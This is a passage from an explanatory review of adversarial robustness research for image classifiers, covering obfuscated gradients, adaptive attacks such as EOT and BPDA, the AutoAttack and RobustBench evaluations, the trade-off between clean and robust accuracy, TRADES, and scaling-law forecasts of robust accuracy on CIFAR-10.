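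The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws at each step. If the gradients for one pixel in four draws are +3, −2, +1 and +2, their average is +1, so the attack raises the pixel's value. An attack based only on the second draw would have lowered it.

One of the nine defences enlarges a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and the defence's inventors had dismissed an attack on a large number of them as computationally impossible. But EOT needs only a sample of combinations at each step to get a good enough estimate of the average over all of them. On images the network originally classified correctly, the inventors' strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy, and EOT reduced it to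 zero. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times it was tested.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences run an image through a cleaning step many times before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all these repetitions together. If each of 100 repetitions multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the gradient shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows to almost 14,000 times that size.

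Defense-GAN works this way. It has a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z) resembling the training data. To classify an image x, it searches for the z whose image is closest to x and classifies G(z) instead. The hope is that the generator cannot reproduce adversarial changes. (Later defences use diffusion models to clean images in a similar way.)

Athalye and colleagues avoided the long backward pass by reparameterisation, searching over the generator's input z for an image G(z) that lies close to x but gets the wrong label. A perfect cleaning procedure would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. This attack always found an adversarial example, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended MNIST network.

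However, the real Defense-GAN does not clean images perfectly. Its search often moved the adversarial image to a different, harmless one, so the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they broke just partially, and some of its remaining robustness came from its imperfect search. They also used BPDA rather than reparameterisation against PixelDefend, which cleans images with another kind of generative model.

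The table compares some of the original claims with the results of the re-tests. All figures are for an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, except those for the input transformations, where both the original tests and the re-tests used the L2 norm.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
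| Input transformations such as image quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Mądry's adversarial training and a variant of it were the only two defences Athalye and colleagues examined that did not obfuscate gradients. They could not refute the claims made for Mądry's method. It kept 47% accuracy under their attack, slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper, so their attack was no stronger than the original test. They note that adversarial training is difficult on ImageNet.

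Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had similarly found that a combination of weak detectors resisted adaptive attacks little better than the individual detectors did.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence has obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so it has probably got stuck.
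- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, while its inventors' white-box attack had left 80%.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image altogether, so every attack should succeed. Against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, the inventors' unlimited attack fooled the network less than 5% of the time.
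- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Any of these five signs is good evidence that a test has gone wrong. Later papers also took the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not obfuscate gradients, but Athalye and colleagues had written that the signs might not cover every case.

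*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample. It studies parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns during training how much to add. The method's inventors reported that it shows none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without added noise. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, the network without noise had 50.94% accuracy and the one with noise in its weights had 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The noise had probably also weakened the adversarial examples used in training.

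Popovic and colleagues found the same pattern in a transformer, a different type of network, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that even this may not reveal every case.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Almost no researchers who proposed a defence in 2017 tried an adaptive attack on it. About a third did in 2018, and most did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and got past all of them.

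Tramèr and colleagues did not need new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The researchers contacted the inventors of every defence. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, obfuscates gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer's outputs are 3.1, 3.0 and 0.5, the layer passes on 3.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the first two outputs into 3.0 and 3.1, the layer passes on 0, 3.1 and 0 instead, which may have a completely different effect on the next layer. The gradient doesn't capture such jumps, because it measures only how the output changes between them.

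The defence's inventors claimed 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues noticed several weaknesses in the tests behind these figures. The attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps from a single starting point. The only black-box test used examples transferred from a separately trained copy, and such examples often fail even against an undefended model.

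They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Next they plotted the loss along a random direction from an image. It stayed flat, jumped to a new level and stayed flat again, even though the largest change on the plot was only 0.1%.

This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. At each step, they estimated the average slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 random changes to it, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. A network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had cancelled the benefit of adversarial training.

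The attack needed roughly two million evaluations per image. The defence still failed, because the claim was that adversarial examples within the budget were rare, and the attack found one for almost every image.

A second case shows that an attack can fail even with EOT if it pursues the wrong goal. The defence adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change too much. Its inventors tested it with EOT and reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. But PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label, and the detector responded to that confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of a natural image from another class. With EOT added, this attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector rejected none of the altered images and was more likely to reject some natural ones.

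Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argue that the original tests did not support the claims made for the defences, but they do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. The problem also affects defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve such defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

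### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and two testers may get different results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed minimum test called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
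- APGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack aimed at nine wrong classes in the same way;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at ever shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. This schedule lets the attack explore the allowed set with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

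The DLR loss deals with the problem that made defensive distillation look robust. For an image with correct class y, it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If a classifier's logits are 10, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 1) = −6/9, or about −0.67. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the DLR loss is −(1,000 − 400)/(1,000 − 100) = −600/900, which is still about −0.67. Multiplying the logits therefore cannot hide adversarial examples from an attack that uses DLR. The same change reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.0026 to a value so small that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to 0, and the gradient also becomes 0. Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits changes from −6 to −600 but does not vanish.

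The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one. For example, logits of 5, 8 and 1, where 5 belongs to the correct class, give +3/7, or about 0.43. The version aimed at a chosen class has a slightly different denominator but is also unaffected by scaling.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack fools a network on the first and second of four images, and another fools it on the second and third, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 25%. The CIFAR-10 results below show how much the choice of attack can matter.

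| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

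On Mądry's network, three of the four attacks give similar results, and Square Attack is weaker. The network with neural level sets keeps 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but only 41.16% under the DLR attack. Its logits were so large that nearly all the cross-entropy gradients were zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective. The k-Winners-Take-All network is not one of those that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did best against it, which is one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

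For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, including eight where it was more than 30. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test using PGD with 180 restarts.

The re-tests also changed the ranking of the defences. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, and its inventors claimed a large improvement over adversarial training. When re-tested, its robust accuracy was only 26.93%, well below Mądry's.

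### RobustBench's rules and early results

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a public leaderboard. Its budgets are fixed, at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the inventors' figures. Each entry needs a public paper, and the inventors must share the network's weights with the organisers. The leaderboard also marks networks trained on extra data, because this gives them a clear advantage.

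A network must also meet three conditions:

- its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero;
- it contains no randomness when it classifies an image;
- it does not run an optimisation loop for each image.

These conditions closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. The conditions exclude defences that no standard attack can test reliably, including some that may be robust. Croce and colleagues accept this bias and say they will relax the conditions if reliable standard tests appear.

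An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to November 2020, lists Mądry's network at 44.04% accuracy under attack. The original paper reported 45.8%. Croce and Hein give the original figure as 47.04%, which matches the organisers' own test in the public CIFAR-10 challenge. Three years of stronger attacks had lowered the result by at most three percentage points from either figure.

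Three other defences on the same leaderboard scored 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. The original papers had reported 32.32% and 15.5% for the first two. An undefended network also scored 0.00%, with a clean accuracy of 94.78%. The three defences therefore offered practically no protection at this budget, although two of them had appeared at major conferences.

### What a fixed benchmark misses

Because AutoAttack is a known attack, designers can tune a defence to withstand it, deliberately or not. RobustBench therefore invites others to submit adaptive attacks. It also flags a result as possibly unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. This automates the check for black-box attacks that do better than white-box ones and, like that check, can miss a defence that obfuscates gradients.

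The leaderboard shows two figures for each network, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy. The second is the lowest accuracy under any valid attack, including AutoAttack, so it is never higher than the first. Each result is only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, so the lowest is the most informative.

The difference is usually small. In the 2021 version of the leaderboard, the top network scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its developers added another attack. For Mądry's network, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points. The k-Winners-Take-All network is an exception. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from the claimed 52.4% to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it further, to 7.40%.

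*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, a method that automatically builds a combination of attacks from AutoAttack's components. AutoAE may find a stronger combination of known attacks, but it does not show why a new defence makes those attacks fail. Finding that out was the decisive step in breaking k-Winners-Take-All.

A fixed budget also leaves out changes such as rotation, and Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

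## What adversarial training costs and how far it has improved

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of the test images correctly after ordinary training but only 87.3% after adversarial training. The method also takes several times as much computation and needs far more training data. Since 2017, researchers have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 44% to almost 74% and recovered much of the lost accuracy on unaltered images. Most of the gain came from better training procedures and millions of additional images.

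### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. For 90 of them, Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

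| Dataset and budget | Networks compared | Mean change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 contains pictures of the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but divided into 100 classes. When Bunzel also allowed comparisons with closely related architectures, only two robust networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

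The mean loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 matches Mądry's original figure, but some progress is hidden because the mean covers entries from 2018 to 2024. The ten most robust networks on that list have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%. The comparison still probably understates the loss, because many robust networks were trained on additional images that their ordinary counterparts were not.

### Reliable and fragile features

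Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave a simple model in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise that leans slightly towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. Each feature alone predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features over the reliable one.

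An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that uses their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of that size cannot turn the reliable feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of the inputs where the reliable feature is wrong. The attacker can make any ordinary input look like one of those, so under attack the classifier gets at least four fifths of ordinary inputs wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

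Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such fragile features in real images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image as the target class. To a person, most of the resulting images look mislabelled, with dogs labelled "ship" and trucks labelled "frog".

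A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all images of the same true class, such as dogs, received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would make systematic mistakes on the test images. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% correctly, so the small changes must have contained features that predict the true class of natural images.

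Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks use these "non-robust features" because they improve accuracy, and that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by making networks do without them. The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples exploit such features. In a published comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but contain no features useful to another.

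A different kind of evidence supports the existence of fragile features. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) kept only a few directions in which images hardly vary. Ordinary classifiers trained on these directions alone reached high accuracy, but a robust classifier cannot use them because a small change can erase all the information they contain.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

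People recognise CIFAR-10 images accurately and are rarely misled by small changes, which suggests that real images differ from Tsipras's model. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made this argument precise by measuring the L-infinity distance between images of different classes. Even the closest pairs in CIFAR-10 were about 0.21 apart, while the budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. A classifier could therefore assign everything within 0.031 of an image to that image's class without assigning any point to two classes. It would then be perfectly accurate and robust on these images.

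Prach and Lampert prove that such a classifier can exist even when training cannot find it. In their construction, an input has reliable features that are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. Another feature gives the label directly but is so small that an attacker can erase it.

With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction uses 22 reliable features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these. An ordinary classifier needs only the small feature and is always right. A classifier that applied the rule would be robust, but no training method can infer an arbitrary rule from 1.2% of its cases. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, barely better than guessing.

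This is a worst case, because the labels of natural images do not follow arbitrary rules. But it offers an explanation for the trade-off that fits Yang's measurements: classifiers that are both accurate and robust may exist but require far more data than researchers have. If so, more data should raise both clean and robust accuracy, as it does on CIFAR-10.

Combined networks provide further evidence that much of the loss is avoidable. *MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. According to RobustBench, it reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The most robust single network reaches 75.22% and 42.66%, so the combination gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still well below the 96.08% that the best ordinary networks reach.

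### The TRADES loss

If there is a trade-off, a designer may want to choose a point on it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced a training loss for this purpose, called TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

L(x, y) + β · [ maximum over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) stands for the network's class probabilities and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The attack therefore searches for the change that most alters the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Mądry's objective has no separate term for the unaltered image.

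The weight β (beta) controls how much a stable answer counts compared with a correct one. Suppose two networks each choose between two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 on the altered one. Network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6, so it is less confident on the unaltered image but more stable.

| | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 5 |
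|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Network B | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

With β = 1, network A has the lower loss, and with β = 5, network B has a much lower loss than A. At β = 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary training.

On RobustBench, a TRADES network has 53.08% robust accuracy, about nine points higher than the 44.04% of Mądry's network with the same architecture. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower, at 84.92% compared with 87.14%. The TRADES network's perturbation limit was slightly smaller (0.031 rather than 8/255), and part of its gain in robust accuracy may have come from when training stopped.

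### Robust overfitting and the need for data

Ordinary networks can usually train for a long time without losing accuracy on new images. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that adversarially trained networks' robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first reduction in the size of the training steps and then declined, while it kept rising on the training images. They called this robust overfitting.

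The best remedy was to stop training when robust accuracy peaked on a separate set of images. Other common remedies, such as stronger regularisation and altered copies of the training images, did not work significantly better than early stopping when used alone. With early stopping, Mądry's original method matched nearly all the improvements that later papers had claimed, including those of TRADES. Rice's network has 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, though it is wider than the TRADES network.

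Overfitting usually indicates too little data, and theory suggests that robust training needs more. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points scattered around opposite centres. In their setting, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the training method. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, that square root is about 55.

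A classifier learned from one example has a small error in every weight. As with the linear classifier earlier, the effects of these errors mostly cancel out under random noise, but an attacker can choose changes that make them add up. Reducing the errors requires more examples.

The additional examples do not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to label 500,000 similar photographs from the web. They then trained a robust network on both sets. Some of the automatic labels were wrong, but the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use labels. The network reached 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, both higher than TRADES achieved with CIFAR-10 alone.

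### Computing cost and single-step training

Adversarial training now usually uses a ten-step attack, which makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

A one-step attack would avoid most of this extra computation, but Mądry's networks trained that way had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that one step can be enough if the attack starts from a random point within the budget, takes a step slightly longer than the budget, and then projects the result back within it. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after six minutes of training. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 43.21%, close to Mądry's.

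But single-step training can collapse suddenly. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under PGD can fall from over 40% to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. The loss around each image becomes so curved that a single long step overshoots the adversarial examples, and from then on the network trains on harmless changes. Wong and colleagues, who named this failure catastrophic overfitting, guarded against it by regularly running PGD on a few training images and stopping training when accuracy dropped.

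The risk of collapse grows with the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared faster methods with ten-step PGD training on the same small network at several budgets. "Free" training uses each gradient computation twice, once to update the attack and once to update the weights. N-FGSM is a one-step method that starts from stronger random noise, and N-AAER adds a penalty meant to prevent the collapse. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

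| Dataset and training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, free training | 40.23% | 28.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |
| CIFAR-100, N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, N-AAER | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| CIFAR-100, ten-step PGD | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

On CIFAR-100, the one-step methods stay within about one point of PGD training up to 16/255, so most of PGD's extra computation brings little benefit there. At 32/255, the plain one-step method collapses. PGD training avoids the collapse on both datasets, but its 11.48% on CIFAR-10 is hardly better than giving every image the same label.

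### How robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose

RobustBench contains enough networks of the same design to roughly separate the main causes of progress. Most of the leading entries are WideResNets, whose names give their depth in layers and then their width. On WideResNet-34-10 without extra training images, Mądry's method reaches 44.04% robust accuracy and the best later method, from 2022, reaches 58.04%, so better training procedures alone account for about 14 points.

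The table shows results at 8/255, as listed by RobustBench, from three papers that allow comparisons of network size and data: *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

| Year | Network | Added training images | Clean | Robust |
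|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.64% | 56.82% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | web photographs | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | web photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
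| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Without added images, the larger network's robust accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than the smaller one's. With web photographs added, the gap was 3.1 points, so size helps mainly when there is enough data. On WideResNet-70-16, adding the photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8.

Images generated by diffusion models improved robustness as much as real photographs did, and later more. The diffusion models were trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, and RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. Why the generated images help is not obvious, but one likely reason is that a network cannot memorise millions of different images as easily as 50,000, which would limit robust overfitting.

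The quality of the generated images mattered more than their number. The 2023 networks were trained on images from better diffusion models. They used between a fifth and half as many images as the 2021 networks, but their robust accuracy was about four points higher. The two papers used different training settings, so the better images may not explain the whole gain. Architecture changes have mattered less. A redesigned WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of generated images reached 71.07%, a gain of 0.4 points.

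### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on generated datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. They used seven generator settings to vary image quality, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero if they match perfectly. The seven datasets had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The researchers used TRADES with β = 5 and usually showed each image to a network only once.

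They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. For perfect generated images, with an FID of zero, the formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. (The β here has nothing to do with the TRADES weight.) A larger network shrinks the first term and a larger dataset the second, but neither affects E. Lower image quality increases both B and E. With one of the better generators, the fitted E was 0.56, and with perfect images it would fall to 0.48.

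According to the formulas, a hundredfold increase in computation is best used for a network about 13 times larger and a dataset about 7 times larger if the generated images are good. With the worst generator, the factors are about 29 and 3.5, because adding poor images helps less. Previous leading networks had been too large for their datasets. A network with less than a third of the parameters of the 70.69% network, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%.

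The best network from Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors.

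A forecast that extends a billion times beyond the largest training run is very uncertain. It also applies only to WideResNets trained in this way, and a better method could have a different limit. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked for independent evidence that some attacked images have no right answer.

Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without any change. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions of these images. The three people were on average 25% less accurate on them than on the originals. If they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

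The team counted an image as valid if two of the four classifiers recognised the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed a clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

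These results show that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what people see in a CIFAR-10 picture. They also qualify Yang's measurements, since two photographs can be 0.21 apart while a change of 0.031 can make one of them ambiguous. The figure of 727 is less certain, because only three people took part, all from the research team, and the rule did not account for whether they had recognised the unaltered image. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence, because the human estimate includes the images this particular network got right.

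### The highest scores in 2026

In spring 2026, the leading networks on RobustBench had the following accuracy. The ImageNet and L2 figures come from the software package that Croce and colleagues publish with the leaderboard. The package leaves out a few of the leaderboard's entries.

| Dataset and budget | Robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
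| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Ordinary networks score 0% on both CIFAR-10 tests and on the ImageNet test. The much lower score on CIFAR-100 fits the explanation based on data, since each of its classes has only 500 real training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists contained no entry newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or fewer researchers may simply be submitting their networks. Higher scores may exist elsewhere, but they are harder to compare without RobustBench's own test.

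*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to networks that others have already trained. Its version of Bartoldson's network scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack that used BPDA to get around blocked gradients lowered this to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. The score on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original's 42.66%. Bunzel's comparison still lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

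### Data volume without adversarial training

The gains on CIFAR-10 came from adding data to adversarial training. Some ordinary image models have now learned from billions of pictures, which raises the question of whether more data alone makes a network robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured geometric masks over the picture, added objects, fog and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the same object. The changes could be any size as long as people could still recognise the object.

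On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. The formula for this trend gives a rate of about 36% at 1.2 million images and 23% at 22 billion, a modest drop for 18,000 times as much data. The rate fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so neither trend isolates a single cause.

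The choice of training images seems to matter at least as much as their number. Attacks on the most robust model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time. Its developers had selected its training images carefully, and two models trained on about 155 times as much data were slightly less robust. Many models trained on uncurated pictures and captions from the web were less robust than the size of their datasets would suggest.

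None of these attacks used a model's gradients to search for a worst-case input, so their success rates cannot be compared with AutoAttack scores. A model may withstand fog and masks and still fail under PGD. The study is therefore not evidence that more data can replace adversarial training against a white-box attacker.

### Other norms, budgets and kinds of change

Robustness at one budget does not guarantee robustness at a larger one, as Mądry's MNIST network showed. Robustness under one norm also guarantees little under another. Robustness to all L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to L2 changes of up to 0.031, because an L2 change can fall entirely on a single value. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is about 16 times as large.

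In practice, robustness trained under one norm can carry over to another, but how much depends on the norm. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a CIFAR-10 network trained for L-infinity still classified more than half the images correctly under L2 attacks, but only a small minority under L1 attacks. An L1 budget allows large changes to a few pixels, which L-infinity training never includes. For this reason, *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes testing networks from the L-infinity leaderboard with L2 and L1 attacks as well.

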